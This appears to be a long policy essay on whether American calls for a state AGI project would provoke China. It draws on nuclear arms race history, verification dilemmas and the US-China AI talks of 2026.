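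### How much the calls can take credit for

On the main policies that advocates of a state project wanted and others did not, Washington did nothing or did the opposite. This is the clearest test of whether their calls changed policy. Congress did not create the program, and the administration loosened controls on chip exports to China, although an official who believed that AGI would decide the contest would have had strong reason to tighten them. The chip controls that did fit the advocates' view came in October 2022, before Aschenbrenner or the commission had written about a project.

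Faster permitting for data centers is the best evidence that the calls had some influence on policy. When the 2024 report came out, Helberg offered it as an example of what government and industry could do together, according to ThePrint. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up these permits, and by then Helberg had been chosen for a senior State Department post. But OpenAI and the rest of the industry were lobbying for help with data centers at the same time, with more money and better access than the commission had, so Trump would very probably have issued the order anyway.

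The calls may have had more effect on how officials talk than on policy. Officials rarely compared American AI to the Manhattan Project before the commission did, but such comparisons were common within a year. Even here, the only evidence is the order of events, and the metaphor is obvious enough that several people could have thought of it independently.

Language matters in this dispute because Rendall and colleagues worry about the combined effect of many American statements. A president who says he is racing for "Super Intelligence" adds more to that effect than an advisory commission could. If the commission and Aschenbrenner had kept quiet, he would probably still have talked about winning, and American policy toward AI at the end of 2026 would most likely have been much the same, though with fewer comparisons to the atomic bomb.

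## What the atomic bomb and later arms races show

By 2026 American officials often compared AI to the atomic bomb, and both critics and supporters of a state AGI project cite nuclear history. One can use that history as a rough test of what makes a rival respond, by asking whether each government had heard an announcement, suspected a secret program, or seen the other side's weapon work before it decided to build its own.

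### The race with Germany

The physicists who urged Roosevelt in 1939 to look into an atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. German scientists had discovered fission, and nobody outside Germany knew how far they had gone since. Roosevelt approved the work in October 1941, and large-scale funding followed.

Germany turned out not to be racing to build an atomic bomb. According to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), the Nazi leadership considered a crash program and decided against it in June 1942. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers that the program would have used. Belfield adds that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that fission wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, but the practical reasons would probably have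 been enough on their own.

The United States spent most of the Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion after Germany had dropped out of the race to build a bomb. The Americans had guessed wrong about a secret program, without being misled by any German announcement, and the secrecy kept them from discovering their mistake. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project. That is easier to say in hindsight, because Germany had not yet decided to drop out when Roosevelt approved the work, and waiting for proof could have been disastrous.

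The project also outlasted its original purpose. Germany surrendered on May 7, 1945. That July, Leo Szilard and some 70 other scientists petitioned President Truman, reminding him that they had meant the bomb as a defense against the Nazis. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August.

Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, because the United States might never have spent so much in peacetime. The figure of a decade is a guess, but the Soviet Union seems very unlikely to have had a bomb by 1949 without an American one to copy.

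### The Soviet bomb

Soviet leaders were responding to a real American program, which Washington kept secret until it bombed Hiroshima. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on fission. Flyorov took this silence to mean they were working on a bomb. Soviet spies were also reporting on the British research. The Soviet government restarted its own uranium work that September and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge of a small laboratory in 1943. Belfield does not count this work as a serious nuclear program.

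The Soviet atomic program grew enormously after the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Two weeks later, Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, his former secret police chief, with sweeping powers over money, factories and labor. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, years earlier than many American officials had expected.

Stalin's spies had told him about the Manhattan Project long before Hiroshima, but at first he responded only by setting up a laboratory. He began a crash program after the United States used the bomb. The war explains part of the difference. In 1942 German armies were deep inside the Soviet Union and Stalin had little to spare, but by August 1945 he could move people and factories to new work.

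Nobody had publicly called for the Manhattan Project, so the Soviet bomb program isn't evidence of how a rival would respond to such a call. But secrecy didn't prevent an arms race. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States was working on a bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. If leading American AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing and attending conferences, their Chinese colleagues would probably notice too.

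### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. On November 7, a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which warned that the United States was falling behind in missiles and called for a large build-up. The report was secret, but newspapers had published its main points by the end of the year.

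In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by saying that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In 1961 American intelligence found four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about 40.

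The American build-up continued after analysts discovered the mistake. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs.

The Gaither Report is the closest precedent for the commission's recommendation, because in it outside advisers called for a rapid build-up against a rival they believed was ahead or soon would be. The report does not seem to have led Moscow to build more missiles. According to Belfield, the Soviets decided against a large ICBM force in 1958, within about a year of the report. This is some evidence that a public American call does not always lead a rival to start a matching program. But the first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome and expensive that Khrushchev had good reason not to build many, whatever Americans said.

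The Soviet Union responded after the United States had deployed missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which many historians see as partly a cheap way to offset the American lead. The Soviet Union then began a large ICBM build-up, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. The humiliation of withdrawing from Cuba and a change of leadership in 1964 probably also contributed to the build-up.

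Belfield thinks an American speech also provoked the Soviet Union. On October 21, 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric made clear publicly that the United States knew it was ahead. Belfield considers the Soviet test of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded, nine days later, part of an immediate response, but Khrushchev had announced the test on October 17, before the speech. It is more plausible that, as Belfield also suggests, the speech exposed Khrushchev's bluff and helped bring on the Cuban missile crisis.

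Americans did respond to Khrushchev's boasts, but they had seen Sputnik in orbit and had reason to believe them. DeepSeek's model had a similar effect in January 2025. Senator Chuck Schumer told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). But announcements alone can also cause alarm. China's 2017 AI plan worried American officials well before China had a model that matched American ones.

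Belfield's essay draws on the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND in the late 1950s. Ellsberg and a young colleague sincerely believed in the missile gap, and they didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect from it. Belfield worried in 2022 that people who work on AI safety would make the same mistake about an "AGI gap" with China and call for a national sprint. The essay's first piece of advice, to find out whether there really is a race, is nearly the opposite of what Michael Kuiken told his fellow commissioners.

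Most of Belfield's examples are mistaken races, because those were what Belfield was looking for. One is an earlier "bomber gap" in the 1950s, when the United States built a fleet of over 2,500 bombers while the Soviet Union produced only 93 of the model that had alarmed the Americans. But Belfield acknowledges that governments also underestimate their rivals, as the United States did with the Soviet atomic bomb.

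### Star Wars

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, is the closest parallel to a publicly announced AGI project. On March 23, 1983, President Reagan announced a research program to intercept nuclear missiles in flight, although the technology to do so did not exist. A working system might have allowed the United States to attack first and then stop whatever missiles the Soviets had left. Some people now expect a similar advantage from superintelligence.

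Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) reconstructs the Soviet response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defense industry. Soviet leaders denounced the plan at once but did little else about it. The commission that supervised weapons programs planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig found none related to SDI.

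The Soviets reacted faster to a weapon that was already being tested in flight. In 1984 the United States twice tested a rocket that a fighter plane could launch at satellites. Two weeks after the second test, Moscow approved a similar system called Kontakt, which Podvig regards as a direct response. Officials must have been considering it already, since two weeks is too short to plan a weapon. Still, the main Soviet response to SDI took more than two years.

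On July 15, 1985, the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs, one for missile defenses on the ground and the other for weapons in space. Most of the projects were older than SDI, though together they looked like a program to match it. The government had first approved the newest Moscow missile defenses in 1978, and a laser for attacking satellites dated from 1976. Officials even included the Mir space station. The few new projects included explosive mines for use in space. The programs committed the government only to having the technology ready by 1995 in case it wanted to build a defense.

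Soviet defense officials welcomed SDI because it helped them get money for projects they already wanted. A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely to be in place before about 2000, but the industry still got its programs approved. Chinese laboratories could use American talk of an AGI project in the same way.

The Soviet attempt to match SDI soon faded. Engineers rushed to launch a mock-up of the space laser, but in early 1987 officials canceled its weapons experiments, apparently to avoid embarrassing Moscow in arms talks. A software error kept the mock-up from reaching orbit that May, and work on the laser stopped within months.

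By then, the Soviets were looking for cheaper ways to defeat an American shield. Two days after Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, the Politburo asked for proposals. Engineers suggested missiles that rotated so that a laser couldn't keep heating the same spot, and others that split into several parts early in flight to create more targets. The government kept these ideas as contingency plans and never put them into service.

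Three of the anti-SDI projects reached flight tests by 1990: two anti-satellite weapons and a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defenses. One of the anti-satellite weapons entered service in April 1991 and was withdrawn two years later. Russia tested the glider again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to newer American defenses.

SDI also hindered disarmament. At Reykjavik, the Soviets offered large cuts in nuclear weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit the program. Podvig concludes that SDI mainly encouraged Soviet hardliners. According to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, SDI's first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, has always felt that the program helped end the Cold War, although nobody ever built a true Star Wars defense. Podvig's case is better documented than Yonas's impression, but one adviser's papers can't reveal everything that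 worried Gorbachev.

The Soviet reaction gives critics of an AGI project their best historical example of a government responding to a weapon that did not exist. But Reagan had the power to start a program, and SDI was under way within a year, whereas the commission could only make a recommendation, which Congress did not adopt. Moscow took over two years to answer Reagan, and did so mostly with old projects, so it would be surprising if the commission's report alone had set off a Chinese crash program.

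The search for cheap countermeasures fits the warning about sabotage better, because a government that doesn't want to pay for a matching project may look for ways to disable its rival's.

### Why the United States did not attack China's nuclear sites

In the early 1960s, American leaders considered stopping China's nuclear program by force. Mao Zedong had authorized a full-scale program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. American deployments of nuclear weapons on Taiwan in 1958 strengthened his belief that China needed a bomb, so his program, too, was partly a response to existing weapons.

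President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. An aide recalled him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that his administration seriously considered such action. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of options that included sabotage, blockades, air strikes and even a tactical nuclear weapon. But the Chiefs thought it unrealistic for the United States to use open military force alone.

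In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested and said the bomb would make China more restrained. That September, Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach the nuclear sites without being shot down.

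Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most thorough case against a strike on China's nuclear facilities. His 1963 study concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia and that China would probably use them to deter attack. In April 1964 he estimated that destroying the facilities would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China could then rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States might also have failed to find all the important sites.

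Johnson was right to worry about intelligence. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and they misidentified a plant at Baotou as the source. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts thought was behind schedule. An attack aimed mainly at Baotou would have left Lanzhou running.

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting China test a nuclear bomb was better than launching an unprovoked attack. Johnson, who was running for election as the candidate of peace, agreed. His advisers approached Moscow once more, without success. China exploded its first bomb on October 16.

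Earlier that September, another official had suggested that Secretary of State Dean Rusk hint publicly at a strike. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help the Chinese prepare and give them a justification for their weapons. Critics now make much the same objection to calls for an AGI project. But China was only weeks from its test by then, so a speech could hardly have influenced its decision to build a bomb.

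The episode is a reason to doubt that China would attack an American AGI project. In 1964 the United States was far stronger than China, which had no nuclear weapons yet, and it still held back from attacking. But American officials could tolerate a Chinese bomb partly because they expected it to change so little. Chinese leaders would not expect that of an American project if they believed superintelligence would disarm them. They could also start with something less conspicuous than bombs or commandos, such as a cyberattack like Stuxnet.

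### How AI differs from the bomb

The government was the Manhattan Project's only customer, whereas AI already had private owners and paying users when politicians began calling it a new Manhattan Project. A month before the commission's report, Poneman (2024) pointed out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that most of the money, leading developers and intellectual property were in the private sector, so governments could no longer expect to monopolize the technology.

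Belfield's essay defined a national sprint as spending about $84 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Four American companies planned to spend nearly eight times that amount in 2026 without a state project. Chinese leaders can therefore already see that Americans are paying for AI, whereas Soviet leaders could question whether the United States would pay for a bomb or a missile shield.

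Private companies also release their models to the public. The nuclear scholar Rebecca Gibbons, in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), draws on an argument from *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful tool that anybody can use and improve. Unlike a bomb, which does harm when a government uses it, a released model may do harm later, through people its makers don't know.

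Each release of an American model shows rivals what the technology can do. Stalin had to rely on spies until Hiroshima, but a Chinese engineer can test most new American models within hours. If governments respond to working technology more than to proposals, a recommendation from Washington adds little to the evidence Beijing already gets every few weeks. But if a company or the US government kept a model to itself, Chinese officials would have to guess what it could do, as the Americans had to guess about Germany's bomb program.

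Gibbons does find one useful parallel. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Company heads had less of this power by the time her article appeared in September, because the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But they still decided what to build, whereas General Groves's contractors built what he ordered. A commentator in the South China Morning Post made a related point about the Genesis Mission, calling the American state a "mere tenant" of technology it would once have owned.

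The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project makes AI look nobler than it is. He contrasts bomb makers "wrestling with their souls" with an industry that runs on greed, junk bonds and clever financing. He also repeats a colleague's observation that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. In 2026, a sudden halt to AI investment could seriously damage the American economy.

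This makes it harder for the United States to promise restraint. Reagan could have agreed to limit SDI at Reykjavik without hurting many investors. A president who agreed to limit frontier AI would face companies and shareholders with much to lose, and Beijing would have reason to doubt that the promise would last.

### A small set of cases

Governments in these cases responded most strongly to weapons that worked. Stalin started his crash program to build an atomic bomb after Hiroshima, and the Soviet missile build-up followed the American one. Reagan's announcement of the Strategic Defense Initiative brought protests and helped Soviet weapons designers get money, but it did not lead to a lasting Soviet equivalent.

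Suspicion of secret programs could be just as powerful. It drove the Manhattan Project and, in part, a Soviet biological weapons program. President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed its stock. The Soviets apparently assumed that the Americans would cheat, although the United States kept its promise. They signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built what Belfield describes as the largest biological weapons program in history.

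On this evidence, a convincing demonstration of AGI would probably do more to start a Chinese crash program than any number of recommendations. A secret American project could be as provocative as a public one if Chinese officials found signs of it and assumed the worst. That weakens the case for keeping a project secret, but not Benjamin Todd's advice that Americans shouldn't start one.

These cases are too few to support a firm rule. All of them involved the United States and most involved the Soviet Union, so they mostly show how two governments learned to treat each other. People remember them because they were dramatic, and have presumably forgotten many announcements that rivals ignored. None closely resembles an advisory body publicly asking for a technology that private companies are already trying to build and sell.

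## Whether a state project could be made less threatening

If secrecy would not reassure Beijing, the United States could try to design a state AGI project that looked less dangerous. Success would depend partly on whether Beijing objected to any American state project, or only to one that sought dominance.

### The aim and the project

Benjamin Todd heard a suggestion in China that a state-led project would change attitudes fastest if its explicit goal was American dominance. If the project had a narrower purpose, such as protecting American networks, the US government would at least not be telling Chinese planners that the project was directed against them.

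In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether Washington should start a state project, but asks how to reduce the dangers of one. She wants its leaders to plan from the beginning for what they would do with AGI. The plan should be nonviolent, preserve adversaries' sovereignty and give them no cause to retaliate. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and says that if it can't be done, the leaders should turn to diplomacy. But she also thinks that keeping autocratic states from dominating the world should be a key American priority, which Chinese officials would understand to include China.

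A promise about aims also matters less the more powerful the technology is. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI, whether it belongs to a company, a country or a group of countries, becomes a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. If Chinese leaders expected that, they would fear the leading American project whoever ran it and whatever it promised. If they expected AGI to bring a more ordinary advantage, they would learn more from the declared aim, because it would suggest how Washington meant to use that advantage.

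### How one project might calm the race

A country that is far ahead has less reason to hurry, so speeding up American work now could reduce racing later. Forethought, a research organization, examines this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it describes as a rough research note. Pooling the computing power of all the Western companies would probably speed up their work. If China did not speed up too, the United States could then have a large enough lead to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, the period in which Forethought thinks safety work would be most valuable.

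China might respond to a single American project by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently than the US. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic than separate companies and might be less inventive. A government that created the project to beat China could also find it politically difficult to pause, even with a larger lead. This counts against calls for a project too, since the arguments that persuaded Congress to fund it would make its main safety benefit, the chance to pause, harder to get.

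A merger would also end competition among American AGI companies, which Aschenbrenner sees as a reason they can't safely build superintelligence. Forethought thinks the gain might be modest, because teams inside one project could still race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has some good effects, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

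A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more government help in running them, but it would also give China more reason to attack, and to attack sooner. A large enough project could also have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require it of them.

Forethought is unsure how a single US project would affect racing with China overall, but its best guess is that racing would intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal American models. It says this guess could be wrong if China lacked the computing power to compete. Forethought objects to a single project mainly on domestic grounds, because it would put too much power in too few hands.

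A state project would also give Beijing a single American body to deal with. A president could order it to stop, whereas stopping several private companies would take new laws or a fight in court. That would make an American promise of restraint easier to keep, though Beijing would be negotiating with an organization created to build AGI before China does.

Most of these benefits come from merging the companies, but the commission proposed contracts with several of them. Its plan would have announced a national race while keeping much of the rivalry among American developers.

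### Aschenbrenner's offer to China

Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan in *Situational Awareness* depends on a large lead. He argues that with only two months, the United States would have to rush through the intelligence explosion with no margin for safety. With two years, it could pause for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power from making the systems more capable to making them safe.

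He would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would decisively win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. He expects Beijing to agree because it would know that it had lost. He bases the deal on nuclear policy, in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for promises not to build bombs.

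The plan's weakness is its timing. Beijing has to become certain that it will lose, but only after it can no longer prevent the loss. Aschenbrenner himself hopes the deal would avert "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage, and he notes in passing that each side will have a strong incentive to disable the other's computing clusters before the leader pulls away for good. China might therefore act before Washington was confident enough of victory to make the offer.

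China would also have to trust the promise of noninterference. It could check whether American medicines and power plant designs arrived, but it would have no way to enforce the rest of the bargain against a country with a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states can change their incentives when survival is at stake.

Nuclear history supports Aschenbrenner less than he suggests. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, while it alone had the bomb, the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and kept working on its own bomb. It had thousands of warheads by the time it helped negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Aschenbrenner could answer that the handful of bombs the United States had in 1946 gave it far less power than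 he expects from superintelligence. But the prospect of the United States gaining that much power would also give China more reason to act early.

Washington could instead make the offer at the start of the project, when China would still have something to bargain with. Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty would be too easy to break. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he is too pessimistic about international collaboration and doesn't adequately consider a pause. *Panda vs. Eagle*, another reply, agrees with much of his analysis but argues that a cooperative strategy toward China would serve American interests much better, partly because AGI may not be controllable.

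### Knowing how far ahead the project is

A project can use part of its lead to be more cautious only if it knows how big the lead is. If it overestimates China's progress, it will hurry unnecessarily, as the Manhattan Project did after Germany had given up on a bomb, and if it underestimates that progress, it may pause for too long. The possibility of theft makes the lead harder to estimate, because China could erase a two-year lead overnight by stealing a model, without any new construction for satellites to detect.

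Katzke and Futerman point out that the case for racing depends on rivals racing too. A project would therefore lose its main justification if its rivals turned out not to be racing. Its leaders would need good intelligence to discover this and permission to act on it.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a geopolitics division inside the project to track adversaries' progress. It would also prepare plans for emergencies such as a threat of military action, the theft of a model or news that a rival had built AGI. Under her proposal, the project would stop at set checkpoints until its staff had made a case that it was safe to continue. A board with legal authority from Congress could block the project from training a new model.

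An intelligence unit inside a crash program would have an incentive to report that China was racing, since a finding that it wasn't could lead to cuts in the program's budget. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, was among those who overestimated the Soviet missile force in 1958. Analysts outside the project would be better placed to report that there was no race. The project could also say in advance what evidence about China would lead it to slow down.

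### What Beijing could check

The United States could try to reduce Chinese alarm in several ways, which differ most in how much Beijing would have to accept without verification.

| Measure | What Beijing could check | What it would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive framing | Public statements and published budgets | That the aim would stay the same once the system worked |
| Openness about sites and computing | Buildings, power use and perhaps the number of chips | What the chips were doing, and that there were no other sites |
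| Conditional promise of restraint | Whether Washington had visibly broken it | That Washington would keep it when breaking it would pay |
| Inspected limits on development | Whether known large sites obeyed the limits | That nobody could get the same result at a hidden or smaller site |
| International project that includes China | The work itself, through Chinese staff | That no member had a secret program of its own |
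| Keeping quiet and not starting a project | The absence of large contracts and secret hiring | That American companies were not doing the same work for the government |

Disclosing where data centers are would help saboteurs. It would also reveal little about what the data centers are for, since the same chips can train a customer service model or one that designs weapons.

Inspections raise a related problem. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm a country's compliance may also see enough to threaten its security. The problem is worst when the military and civilian uses of a technology look alike and when the technology is spread throughout the economy. AI in general has both features, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty on all of AI to succeed.

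They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence. A project to build it would need huge data centers that satellites can see, and no country's economy would depend on superintelligence yet. Governments could limit what inspectors learned about military AI by keeping the computers that run it away from those that train new models. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could catch some of what satellites missed.

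This argument was more persuasive in December 2024, when Katzke and Futerman wrote it, than in 2026. By then, American companies were spending so heavily on AI that a data center built to pursue superintelligence would be hard to distinguish from one built to sell AI to businesses. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

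How reliable inspections would have to be depends on what Beijing fears. In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table for the trust dilemma, China holds back if it believes there is more than about an 11 percent chance that the United States is also holding back. Suppose China's estimate starts at 10 percent, and inspectors who would have an even chance of catching a secret American program find nothing. China should then raise its estimate to about 18 percent, which is high enough for it to hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

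But if being left behind would be ruinous, with a payoff of −10 instead of 0, China would need to be about 58 percent sure. Starting again from 10 percent, it would need inspectors with at least a 92 percent chance of catching a cheat. The belief that superintelligence would bring total military dominance gives governments their strongest reason to want a treaty, but it also makes them harder to satisfy with inspections.

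One government could help get a treaty started by pledging to hold back as long as the other does. In a trust dilemma, that pledge gives the other government a reason to do the same. Katzke and Futerman consider a public statement a fairly weak pledge, because a government that broke it would mainly lose credibility. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a state project develop technology for checking an agreement, including controls built into AI chips, and work on standards with other countries. This would at least show that Washington had spent money on being able to stop.

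An international project would reveal the most about its work. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should develop AGI together, and one of its notes, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a plain-English draft of a treaty to set up a project. For China, much would depend on whether it was a member. It would see a project run by the United States and its allies as much like an American one with more money. If China joined, its scientists could watch the work, but the United States would give up the lead that most supporters of a state project want to protect.

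Todd advises that a country wanting to keep its lead should not advertise a project. If there is no project to hide, this approach requires the least trust from Beijing, because Chinese officials would not have to believe any assurances about a program's purpose or limits. They would still see American companies trying to build AGI, so silence could prevent some additional alarm but would not remove the alarm they already felt.

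### The talks of September and November 2026

The two governments tried mild forms of reassurance in 2026. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May. Reuters reported in July that officials would hold the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Even the invitation to talks could be misread. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that July. Similarly, the survey found that Chinese respondents tended to see American de-escalation as weakness.

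During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". Chinese officials evidently understood the new American term as a label for AI, not as an announcement that Washington was building a superintelligence.

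The public statements left out most of what the channel would need to work. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a November 10 speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the governments to compare methods for testing models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network, Washington could use the channel to say that nobody had ordered the attack, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it.

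Accounts of the next summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, differ more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety measures. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

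*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions neither agreement. It says Xi called for better communication about AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, while Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

Bessent's account has gaps too. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which leaves open what counts as major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Neither country could easily check whether a person had really made a decision inside the other's command system. The pledge also concerns the use of AI in war,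 so a government could keep it while running a crash program for AGI.

The talks show that race rhetoric and diplomacy can coexist. Four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump ordered the government to adopt the term "super intelligence", and Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit. Xi still met Trump there, which is hard to reconcile with some critics' view that American talk of winning makes all cooperation impossible.

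But the rivalry seems to have limited what the two sides could agree on. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither government had to give up anything that might help it reach AGI first. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

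The talks also took place without a publicly known American AGI project, so they aren't evidence that Beijing would keep talking if Washington built one. But they weaken the argument that China needs an American state project to have someone to negotiate with. Private companies built the leading American models, and a Treasury secretary still discussed testing them with China.
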